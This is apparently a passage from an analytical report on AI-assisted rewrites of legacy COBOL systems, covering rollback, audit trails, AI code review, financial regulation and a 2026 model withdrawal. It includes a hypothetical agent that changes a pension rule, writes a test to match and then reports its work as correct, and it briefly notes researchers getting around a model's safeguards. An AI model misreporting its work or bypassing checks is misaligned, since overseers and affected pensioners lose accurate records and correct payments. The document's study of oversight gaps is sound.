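How soon an error appears also matters. When engineers at Bloomberg discovered a mistake in a Python migration only in production, they had to redo that migration from the beginning, according to Corchero and colleagues. In a payment system, such a delay would also leave wrong amounts in the records.

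AI can also make careful migrations cheaper. Bloomberg's pipelines proposed changes separately for each repository, so a team could decline or undo its own changes without waiting for thousands of others. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling used coding agents to translate part of the Ladybird web browser. Kling chose what to translate and started with parts of the JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests. An organization that owns a COBOL system could choose the first jobs to translate in the same way.

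Agents could also write the temporary code for the routing rules, the nightly copies and the backward conversion, which makes people reluctant to migrate gradually. The team will throw this code away, so it matters less whether anyone can maintain it for ten years. It still has to be correct, but the team can test the conversion on every record it has.

After cutover, agents could keep the old program up to date, which would keep it usable for longer. If the bank changes a tax rule in the Java system, an agent could make the same change in COBOL, and the team could compare the two systems' outputs on the same inputs. But each change makes the old program less like the one that worked reliably for decades, and somebody who knows COBOL should still review each change.

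Ending a mainframe contract might also become easier to reverse. GnuCOBOL can compile COBOL programs for ordinary computers, and agents could help replace the mainframe services those programs need. The bank would then have its old business rules on unfamiliar machines, which would be of some use in an emergency but very different from the system it left.

Before cutover, AI makes it very easy to start a rewrite again, as Mike Krieger did twice. After cutover, a bank can't discard its customers' transactions so easily. An organization that saves a year of programming could reasonably spend part of the savings on running the old system alongside the new one for longer.

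### How often teams reverse AI-made changes

Few organizations have published first-hand accounts of reversing a whole AI-made migration. This doesn't show that such reversals are rare, because many of the large projects are recent or unfinished, and a bank has little reason to announce that it has gone back to COBOL. The well-documented refusal of yt-dlp's maintainers to support the Rust version of Bun isn't a reversal, because they never moved to it.

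There is more evidence about small changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 accepted changes to public software projects for 90 days. Five coding agents wrote most of them between December 2024 and July 2025, and people wrote the rest:

| Who wrote the change | Share reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
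| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Even these differences may reflect the tasks people gave the agents, because a team might use one agent for simple fixes and another for risky features. The agents are also old by now.

Kraishan's method of counting reversals adds further uncertainty. For each change, the study took the file that the change had altered most and searched the descriptions of later edits to that file for signs of a reversal. This method would miss cases where a programmer rewrote the code without describing the edit as a reversal, and it might count the reversal of a different change to the same file.

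Teams may also repair AI-written code instead of removing it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as people's but received corrections at a 49 percent higher rate. Another study, cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that a separate fix followed 3.68 percent of agents' changes within 30 days, a higher share than for people's changes. Teams can therefore do a lot of repair work even when they reverse few changes.

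All these studies count changes to source code, which is the easiest part of a system to restore. A programmer can undo a faulty change to a public project with one command and publish the old version again. None of the studies measured whether an organization could restore the data that the faulty code had written.

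## Can auditors and reviewers trace what the rewritten system does and why?

A widower asks a pension agency why his pension started at 65 when his neighbour's started at 63. The agency has replaced its COBOL with AI-written Java and no longer plans to go back. To answer him, an auditor has to find out what the new program did with his record, who approved the code that did it, and why the agency has two pension ages at all. Each question needs different records:

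| Question | Where an auditor would look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Code, test results, logs of the payment | Cases that nobody tested |
| Who approved it? | Change log with names, dates and versions | Evidence that the approver read the code |
| Why does the rule exist? | Laws, court rulings, minutes, design decisions | Often all of it |

Approval records for AI-written code are often sparse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular public projects. Only 12,975 had any recorded review, and in 7,625 of those the only reviewers were other agents. People left a record of reviewing about 16 percent of the changes. Maintainers may have read others without commenting, which an auditor could not verify.

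Reviewers seem to pay especially little attention to changes that aren't supposed to alter behaviour. Among public projects that accept some changes without review, 41 percent of agents' refactorings went unreviewed, compared with 8 to 14 percent of people's changes, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). A rewrite is also meant to leave behaviour unchanged, so reviewers may be tempted to let it through too, although the overall share of agents' changes that nobody reviews has been falling.

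### Linking each old rule to its new code

The most useful record for an auditor is a list that connects each business rule to the code that carries it out. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar et al., 2026) describes the format the IT company Infosys uses when a model extracts rules from COBOL. For each rule, the model gives the name of the COBOL paragraph, the exact lines in their original order, and an explanation that must cover every line and branch. It translates variable names into English but keeps the originals in brackets, as in "total credit amount (TOT-CR-AMT-WS)", so a reader can search for them in the old program.

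This format covers only the old code. After a rewrite, the pension agency would need a longer record, such as this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Survivors in category 4 receive a pension from age 63 |
| Old code | Paragraph SET-PENSION-AGE, lines 410–418 |
| New code | Method pensionAge in the class SurvivorBenefits |
| Tests | Recorded cases for ages 62, 63 and 64 |
| Approved by | A named programmer and a named benefits officer, with date and version |
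| Reason | Unknown; the legal department is searching its 1994 files |

If the rewrite keeps the old structure, conventional software can create most of these links by matching names. If it reorganizes the program, the agents should record each link as they translate, because recovering the links later means analysing both programs again. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) recommends a similar practice for new software, in which every section of the design cites the requirement it serves. The paper does not test this recommendation.

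An auditor should be able to trace any rule to the code that implements it, and a randomly chosen method back to a rule. A method without a rule might be harmless supporting code, or it might be unsupported behavior that the model added. The auditor can also test a link by changing a value in the linked code, such as 63 to 64, in a test copy of the system. If the tests listed for that rule still pass, the link is wrong or the tests are too weak.

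### How long it would take to read everything

Someone could also read the code. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that at one organization, colleagues inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68 percent of the defects. Programmers reviewing their own code covered more than 700 lines an hour and found 14 percent. The two groups also differed in whether they had written the code, and people may overlook their own mistakes at any speed.

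| Lines read per hour | Hours for a million lines | Working days for ten people reading four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 125 |
| 300 | 3,333 | 83 |
| 700 | 1,429 | 36 |

Reading code faster saves reviewers less time than it seems to. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7 percent of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8 percent when they read 750. The fast readers found only slightly more errors an hour, about 6 compared with 5.6, and missed far more in the code they covered.

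An agency with only 1,000 hours for review might therefore find about as many errors by skimming 750,000 lines as by reading 150,000 carefully. Careful reading is still the better choice if those 150,000 lines calculate the payments, because the agency can then vouch for that part of the system and has people who know it. These figures come from old, hand-written code with many errors, so an AI translation that already passes its tests would have far fewer.

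*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection of code, partly because studies show that human review produces mostly style corrections, small improvements and questions. Those studies also found that the main value of human review is in spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This is a reason to keep some human review in a legacy rewrite, because staff have a whole new program to learn and reviewing it helps spread that knowledge.

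### Checking samples and translation rules

Suppose the million lines consist of 10,000 translated paragraphs of about 100 lines each. Reviewers read 300 of them, chosen at random, which takes 150 hours at 200 lines an hour. If they find no faults and never overlook one, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all paragraphs, or 100, are faulty. If they notice only 68 percent of faults, the limit rises to about 150.

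Sampling works well for catching mistakes that a model makes everywhere, such as rounding interest wrongly, but it is likely to miss a single wrong pension rule. The agency should therefore read all the payment calculations and sample the rest. When the team finds a mistake in a sample, it should search the whole program for the same mistake and correct every copy.

Reviewers can also check the instructions given to the model for the translation. Bun's rulebook ran to about 600 lines, which a person could read carefully in three hours. A COBOL rulebook might require the Java code to cut off extra decimal places unless the COBOL uses ROUNDED. One person who knows COBOL can approve that rule for every calculation in the system, but the model may not follow it every time. Conventional software can help by listing every Java calculation that rounds differently. Fixed templates like Bloomberg's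 avoid the problem for the code they generate, because the same input always gives the same output.

### Do AI reviewers share the writer's blind spots?

AI models can read a million lines far faster than people can, and the Bun rewrite relied on them for most of its reviews. They catch faults but also miss many. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests, but even at the study's highest effort setting, they accepted 45 to 51 percent of the wrong changes.

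Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 changes the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. The study also used only faults that one set of tests had already missed, and such faults are harder to find than average.

The reviews were still worth having. Shen and colleagues count about 17 percent of test-passing Django changes as wrong. Among 1,000 such changes, the best reviewing model would cut the wrong ones from 167 to about 75, at an average cost of only about nine cents per review. But 75 wrong changes are too many for a payment system if nobody checks any further.

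A stricter reviewer creates a different problem by rejecting correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18 percent. The programs were short exercises with precise instructions, which probably explains why the agent caught every faulty one. At the same rate, an agent reviewing 10,000 correct paragraphs would raise 1,800 false alarms, which would take staff 300 hours to clear at ten minutes each. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that giving models more detailed instructions can make them criticize correct code more often.

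#### Reviews by the same model and by a different one

A model can recognize many of its own mistakes when it reviews its code in a separate step. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written, all with proven security flaws, and identified 70 as vulnerable. The models could recognize most of the vulnerable programs but had not applied that ability while writing them.

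Using a different model as the reviewer can help or hurt, depending on which model is better. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and then review them. These are the shares of correct programs:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
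| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. The reviewers had to submit a final program without running it. An organization can prevent reviewing agents from breaking working code by having them report problems instead of changing the code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured more directly whether reviewers overlook the same things. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by the same model overlapped more in what they found. Both found 52 percent of the errors that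 at least one of them found, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models.

The overlap determines how much a second review adds. Two reviewers that each miss 45 percent of faults will both miss about 20 percent (0.45²) if their errors are independent, but if they always miss the same faults, the second review adds nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, approval by both reviewers can mean either that the code is right or that both have missed the same fault.

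#### Rules that aren't in the code

AI reviewers have the most trouble with rules they cannot work out from the program. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted a violation of such a rule in each of five short functions and had four AI tools review each function five times. One function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis. All 20 reviews missed the error. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed every time, but Claude said in all five reviews that the swapped values were correct.

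Runnable examples of correct behaviour caught all five faults. Zietsman wrote the examples knowing where the faults were, so this shows only that such examples can catch faults. The experiment was also tiny, and the models it used are no longer the newest.

Reviewers of a rewrite can compare it with the old program, a reference that Zietsman's reviewers lacked. A reviewer with both versions could notice that the fuel reserves had changed places, even without knowing aviation rules. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites evidence that AI-generated tests tend to capture what a program does instead of what its owner intended, so agents should also base their tests on the old program.

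### How accurate AI-written documentation is

An auditor who can't read COBOL or Java will depend on documentation, which AI can now write for a whole system. Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026), in *LegacyCodeBench*, found a way to check such documentation without asking another AI model for its opinion:

1. An AI system reads a COBOL program and describes it.
2. Software searches the description for claims it can test, for example that the premium equals the base rate times the risk factor.
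3. It picks inputs, such as a base rate of 200 and a risk factor of 1.5, and runs the original program.
4. If the premium comes out as 300, the claim passes.

A description with no testable claims scores zero for behaviour, so a model can't do well by being vague. A description that invents an input or output variable scores zero for the whole program.

In January 2026, five AI systems scored between 86 and 92 percent for their descriptions of 200 programs. Half the score was for describing the programs' behaviour, and all five scored 89 to 91 percent on that half. Most of the difference between them came from the quality of the writing and its references to the code. At 90 percent, a description with 50 claims might contain about five that failed the check, though the checking software could have caused some of the failures.

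Those results are now dated, since the systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They may also be too favorable. The software could not run the parts of programs that used CICS or a mainframe database, so it compared the descriptions of those parts with fixed patterns. Nikita and Thiyagarajan had no scores from human experts for comparison.

Colombo and colleagues published a newer test in November 2026, but it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already an old model. COBOL experts compared the model's summaries with their own and judged 22 of 30 acceptable. (The paper gives the sample as 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30.) Software also gave each summary a confidence score, based on the model's certainty about its wording and a second model's estimate of how much of the code the summary covered. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high scores, 6 of the 10 with medium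 scores, and none of the 3 with low scores.

Experts could use such a score to decide what to read first. Colombo and colleagues go further and suggest using the high-scoring summaries without expert review. But there were only 17 of these, so the true share of bad summaries among them could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percent. The paper also proposes comparing summaries from several models, but the experiment did not include this, and the method can't detect an error that all the models share.

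Experienced COBOL developers already treat AI output as a draft to check, according to *COBOL-Coder* (2026). They can check it more efficiently by running the program first, as in LegacyCodeBench, and then judging whatever that doesn't settle.

### When the code never contained the reason

Running the old program can confirm that survivors in category 4 receive a pension from age 63, but not a model's explanation that this is because their spouses did dangerous work, which the model may have made up. LegacyCodeBench scores explanations of reasons only by counting words that indicate a reason, so an invented reason could score as well as the true one.

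Claude's confident defence of the wrong fuel reserves shows how convincing an invented reason could be. The pension agency should accept a reason only if it comes with a source, such as a section of a law or the minutes of a meeting, and a person has checked that source. AI can help by searching decades of files for likely sources. If the search finds nothing, the agency should record the reason as "unknown". An organization with a lot of intent debt will have many such entries, but a maintainer who sees "unknown" at least knows to ask before deleting the rule.

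The auditor doesn't always need the original reason for a rule. If current law sets the age at 63 for this category, the agency can justify the payment even if nobody remembers why a programmer added the rule in 1994. If the law sets it at 65, the agency has found an old mistake, or an exception whose legal basis it needs to identify.

### What financial regulators require

Banks and insurers have to keep some of these records by law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, covers the financial sector. The European Union also has detailed technical standards under DORA, and a bank that rewrites a system with AI could try to meet them like this:

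| What the EU standards require | What the bank could show |
|---|---|
| Test and approve systems before use, with more testing for critical ones | Comparisons of the old and new programs, including rare cases |
| Review source code, with both static and dynamic testing | A list of what people read, what software analysed and what the team ran |
| Keep those who approve a change independent of those who request or make it | Approval by a named person outside the team that ran the agents |
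| Document the purpose, scope and expected outcome of each change | The record linking each rule to its old and new code |
| Identify fall-back procedures and who is responsible for them | A rehearsed rollback, with the date after which it stops working |

The standards' articles on IT projects, development and change management do not mention AI, so they apply equally to code written by a person or a model. They require source code reviews but do not require a person to read every line. A bank could therefore review code with a combination of sampling, software checks and AI reviewers. It would probably struggle to show that the review was independent if the team that ran the coding agents also approved the results, even if a second model had reviewed them.

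British rules on operational resilience, which took effect in 2022, focus on the service instead of the code. A bank has to identify its important business services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The limit for payments, for example, doesn't depend on how the bank wrote its software. If staff can't repair AI-written code quickly, the bank has to find another way to restore the service in time.

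US bank examiners use a handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. Its revised booklet on developing, buying and maintaining systems also covers supply chain risks (Federal Reserve, 2024), change management and the end of a system's life (the law firm Orrick, 2024). The booklet describes practices that examiners look at but imposes no new requirements, according to the council's notice (reposted by Publicnow, 2024).

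The European Union's DORA also requires financial companies to plan how they would leave the supplier of any IT service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must take into account the supplier's possible failure. British regulators likewise expect banks to have exit plans for material outsourcing contracts.

These duties clearly matter when a cloud company runs a bank's new payment system, but it is less clear whether they cover the coding agent that wrote the system. The agent no longer supports the payment service in practice if the bank used it once and its own programmers now maintain the code. But if nobody at the bank can correct a payment error without the agent, there is a good case that the agent still supports the service, and the bank would then need a workable plan for maintaining the system without it.

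## Could people or another supplier take over from the AI?

A plan for leaving a coding agent works only if the organization's own programmers, a contractor or a different AI model can do the agent's job. Switching models is much easier than working without one, so an organization that has practised only the switch may overestimate its ability to manage without AI.

### What takeover needs

Whoever takes over needs six things, and any of them can be missing after an AI rewrite:

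| What takeover needs | How it can fail after an AI rewrite |
|---|---|
| Readable code | Agents repeat the same rule in many files, which other agents can search but people lose track of |
| A build that works without the supplier's tools | Only the supplier's service can turn the code into a running program |
| Tests | The supplier keeps them private, or an agent based them on the new code |
| Operating knowledge | Operators know how to restart the old jobs, but the new ones have different steps |
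| People with the skill | The staff who checked the rewrite have left, and their successors have only ever prompted an agent |
| Time | The supplier leaves faster than anyone can learn the system |

The build process is easy to overlook while the supplier keeps it working. Bun's was unusual even before the port to Rust. Its recent Zig versions needed the team's own modified copy of the Zig compiler, according to *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, a May 2026 report in The Register. Zig doesn't accept AI-written contributions, and its maintainers said they would not have wanted these changes anyway. Anyone who takes over the old Bun therefore also has to maintain the modified compiler.

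Tests can mislead a new team. Lyu and colleagues found that tests can become the standard of correct behaviour simply because they exist. The new team may not know which tests came from recordings of the old system and which an agent made up, so the organization should label each test with its origin.

The time a new team has to take over depends on how much notice the supplier gives. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) gave customers 29 days' notice before removing four models from Copilot. If a supplier closed its whole service with the same notice, a new team would have about 20 working days. Six people who each read 300 lines an hour for four hours a day could read 144,000 lines in that time. That might cover the payment calculations, but it is only about a seventh of a million-line system.

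### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with weaker safeguards, to a small number of security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

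The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Willison (2026) had a script send Fable a short message about once a minute to see when it would stop working. The 36th message got a reply, but the 37th, sent at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order, got an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in Copilot the same day. Vercel, a hosting company, told customers it did not know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

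The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers had been without it for almost 19 days.

#### What happened to the teams that used them

The immediate damage seems to have been small. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable had been live for only three days, too short for most organizations to depend on it. Much of the public protest was about security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

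Some developers switched to other models. One wrote in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they had moved their work to Opus 4.8 and that none of their projects stalled. The post is weak evidence because it claims six days of use for a model that had been public for three. Cyrus' *When is Fable coming back?*, from a company that sells a coding agent, treats the loss as more serious than an ordinary downgrade.

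Cyrus also repeats a report from the payments company Stripe that it used Fable to finish a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in one day instead of more than two months. A withdrawal of the model is unlikely to interrupt a one-day migration, and a team that had to wait 19 days for its model would still finish far sooner than by hand. But a bank that needs to repair wrong payments can't wait 19 days.

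The Bun port had the same advantage. Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable for much of it, but he merged the result a month before the withdrawal. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, while customers still had no access to Fable. Rewritten code keeps running without the model that wrote it, so a withdrawal threatens maintenance and unfinished migrations. Fable's withdrawal did delay the public explanation of the port. Gergely met Sumner while the model was unavailable and found him reluctant to say much until it returned.

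Switching models would be riskier for a team halfway through a rewrite. The new model might name things or handle errors differently, leaving the program in two styles. Written coding rules would reduce the problem, provided the team owns them and has tried them with more than one model.

Customers got Fable 5 back with a new safety filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable notifies the user and passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer could end up with a different model partway through a repair. Lyu and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem, in which a supplier's update changes how an agent plans and uses tools even though the team has changed nothing. An organization can check for such changes by giving the agent the same set of tasks after every update.

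#### Switching models is not the same as working without one

Customers lost access to models in less dramatic ways too. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes an outage that came from a supplier and not from Copilot itself:

| Date in 2026 | What customers lost | Warning | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A few hours at most | Almost 19 days for Fable 5 |
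| 16 July | 1.4% of Fable 5 requests in Copilot on average, 31% at the worst point | None | 4.5 hours |
| 2 October | Four models in Copilot | 29 days | Permanently |

Customers could use another model each time. By 12 July, they could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company that Willison (2026) considered to be in the same class as Fable. Teams that tried to change models that summer seem to have managed, but this does not show whether they could have maintained their software without AI.

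The next withdrawal could be harder to cope with if it affects a model that organizations have used for a year, or several suppliers at once. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) explains that, as of October, the US government had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Organizations therefore can't tell in advance which models they might lose. Those outside the United States have more reason to worry, since the June order was about foreign nationals.

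Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* gives sound advice to pay for a backup, but it overstates the risk when it calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability", since Gartner itself considered the practical impact of the restrictions limited. Organizations also need permission to use the backup. GitHub says that administrators may have to enable replacement models, and using Fable required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A bank that takes six weeks to approve a new model under its data rules should approve the backup while its main model is still available.

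### Do people need to understand code that a model can repair?

Some developers now have AI write nearly all their code. In May 2026, Sumner told The Register that "we haven't been typing code ourselves for many months now". By August, he was saying that most proposed changes to Bun came from "Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports that Bun's automated account made 15,800 commits (saved changes) in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner.

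Sumner was describing how his team works, not claiming that nobody needs to understand Bun, but his description could support an argument that organizations don't have to keep that knowledge in people's heads. If any capable model can read, explain and repair a program, the organization can get an explanation whenever it needs one. It would keep that ability when staff retire, and if a supplier withdrew the model, another model could replace it. For an agency whose last COBOL expert left years ago, this would be a clear improvement. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the Bun port shows that projects are no longer locked into a programming language, because a team could move to another one in a week or two.

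Others think people still have to understand the system. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that people who know a program's structure can steer an AI model away from a bad change or get it to write a good fix, while people who don't may be unable to describe what they need. The article also says agents can't keep track of a project's structure over the long term, though this may become less true as models improve.

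Even with better models, people would still have to decide what the system is for and answer for what it does. The agency can use a model to find out that survivors in category 4 receive a pension from age 63, but the model has no authority to decide whether they should. When a widower appeals, the agency needs an official who can defend the decision. These tasks mostly require knowledge of pension rules, though, so the official may never need to read Java.

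How much people need to know about the code itself depends on what goes wrong.

#### An ordinary fault

Suppose a pensioner reports that a payment is $40 short. A benefits officer works out the correct amount, which requires knowing the payment rule but not the code. An AI agent then finds the faulty line, corrects it and adds a test.

Bun's experience supports this. By July, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port, with AI writing the code. It also ran 11 rounds of security checks and began continuous fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report. Bun had excellent tests and still had its designer, so repairs at a typical agency will probably go less smoothly.

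People can become the bottleneck even when the repairs are good. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Reviewing all 2,475 at 15 minutes each would take one person more than 15 weeks of full-time work, although many may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, and agents can do some of the sorting. Bun 1.4 also came out six weeks after the date Sumner had announced in June, but neither Lockwood nor Piirainen shows that the backlog caused the delay. The growing backlog does suggest that writing a change had become easier than deciding whether to accept it.

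#### An outage that also cuts off the AI

The agency's payment run could stop at 2 a.m. when staff can't reach the agent. If the two failures are unrelated, this should happen about once in 50 years, assuming four serious failures a year and an AI service that is down 0.5 percent of the time.

But one event can both cause a serious failure and cut the agency off from its AI supplier. The two may use the same cloud company, or the agency may disconnect itself from the internet after a cyberattack. If this happens in one serious failure in four, the agency will have to manage without its AI supplier about once a year.

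The agency could keep an open model on its own machines, as Oertel and colleagues did for their experiment. That model would probably be weaker than the one the agency normally uses, and it would be unavailable if those machines were also down. Gartner warns that people may be the only fallback for work that needs a frontier model.

In the first few hours, those people mainly need to know which job to restart, whether repeating it would send payments twice, and how to hold back money that has not yet gone out. An agent can write the instructions in advance, but staff should practise them and keep an offline copy. If restarting isn't enough, at least a few people have to be able to find and repair a fault in the payment code. The argument that staff can leave the code to AI therefore fails for the parts of the system that the agency must restore quickly, but not for the rest.

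#### A fault that the model does not recognize

Suppose an agent mistakes the pension age of 63 for an old error, changes it to 65, and writes a test that expects 65. When staff ask the agent to review its work, it reports that the code is correct, much as Claude defended the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment. A second model may miss the same error or have no information about the rule.

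The old program's recorded outputs would reveal the fault if they include anyone in category 4. Otherwise, a benefits officer who knows the law has to notice it, or a widower has to complain. The officer also needs enough confidence to reject a fluent explanation of why 65 is right. It helps if a programmer can read the relevant lines and check one pension by hand.

People who understand the code may still miss a wrong payment, since Oertel's participants missed some faults even when they knew to look for them. Once someone notices the error, the same model can probably fix the code. The agency mainly needs an independent source for the right answer, such as the law, the old outputs or a person who knows the rule.

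An organization could therefore reasonably let its staff stop understanding the code for screens and printed reports, where mistakes are easy to see and cost little. It should keep people who understand payment calculations and recovery well enough to work on them without AI.

### The supply of people who can check the work

COBOL experts are especially important during a rewrite. Asa Kalavade, who runs Amazon's AWS Transform, says in ITPro's *‘You need those experts to even define what these transformations are’* that customers need them to validate translated code, and that COBOL expertise is declining. COBOL has many variants, and a mainframe application may also contain PL/I or the reporting language Easytrieve, so experts have to define a correct translation before anyone can check one. Kalavade says some of Amazon's most valuable specialists spent years writing COBOL and then learned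 to verify translations. The claim that customers need these experts is more credible because Amazon sells the tool and could sell it more easily if customers did not need such scarce people.

After switching to the rewritten code, the organization needs people who know both the new language and the old business rules. A rewrite from COBOL to Java can make hiring easier because Java programmers are easier to find, but new hires will still have to learn the rules.

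New staff also need to practice writing code themselves. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun largely by hand, and that experience helps him judge what agents do to it now. A successor who has only supervised agents will lack that experience, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people who delegate the work learn less from it. An organization could have newcomers make some small changes without AI.

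### Testing a takeover by exercise

The pension agency can test whether someone else could take over by having them try while the supplier is still available. The agency should choose people who did not run the rewrite, because those who did may rely on knowledge they never wrote down.

To test a change of supplier, the agency gives another company's agent the code, tests and records that it owns, but none of the first supplier's private instructions. The new agent then repeats ten past changes, starting each one from the version of the program that existed just before that change. The agency already knows the correct results, so it can see which changes the new agent gets wrong and what information was missing.

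To test whether people could take over, the agency blocks AI tools on a separate copy of the system and sets tasks such as these:

| Task | What a failure might reveal |
|---|---|
| Build the program on an empty machine and check that it matches the version in use | A missing tool, library or licence |
| Restart a nightly job that stopped halfway | Missing or wrong operating instructions |
| Raise the pension age for one category | A rule scattered across the code |
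| Find a planted fault in a payment | Code or tests that staff can't follow |
| Release the correction, then withdraw it | A step that only the supplier's agent can do |

The agency has to enforce the block, because people may use AI anyway, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot. It should also keep the block in place for more than a day or two, since a real crisis can last for months, as TSB's did.

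The results mean little without a comparison to the old system. Suppose the agency's staff needed three weeks to change the pension age in COBOL. If they need four days in the new Java code without AI, the rewrite has made takeover easier. If they need six weeks, it has made takeover harder. An agent might make the change in an hour, but that doesn't affect either conclusion.

An agency with many systems can't test them all every year. For organizations that had used Fable or Mythos, Gartner suggests ranking the affected processes by how important they are, how much the agent does on its own, how easily people can reverse its work and how much the process depends on a particular model. An agency could use the same ranking to decide which system to test first. Gartner also advises checking what AI contracts promise about availability, because most were not written with a government suspension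 in mind.

Some developers did part of this in July 2026, when Anthropic planned to stop including Fable in its subscriptions. nocode.tech, a site about building software with AI, reports that many tried their work on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 before the deadline. They learned how good the results were, what they cost and which steps would break, and moved some of their work immediately. The site gives no names or measurements. These developers were preparing to switch to a different model, but a pension agency would also need to turn the models off and check whether its staff could still pay pensions.
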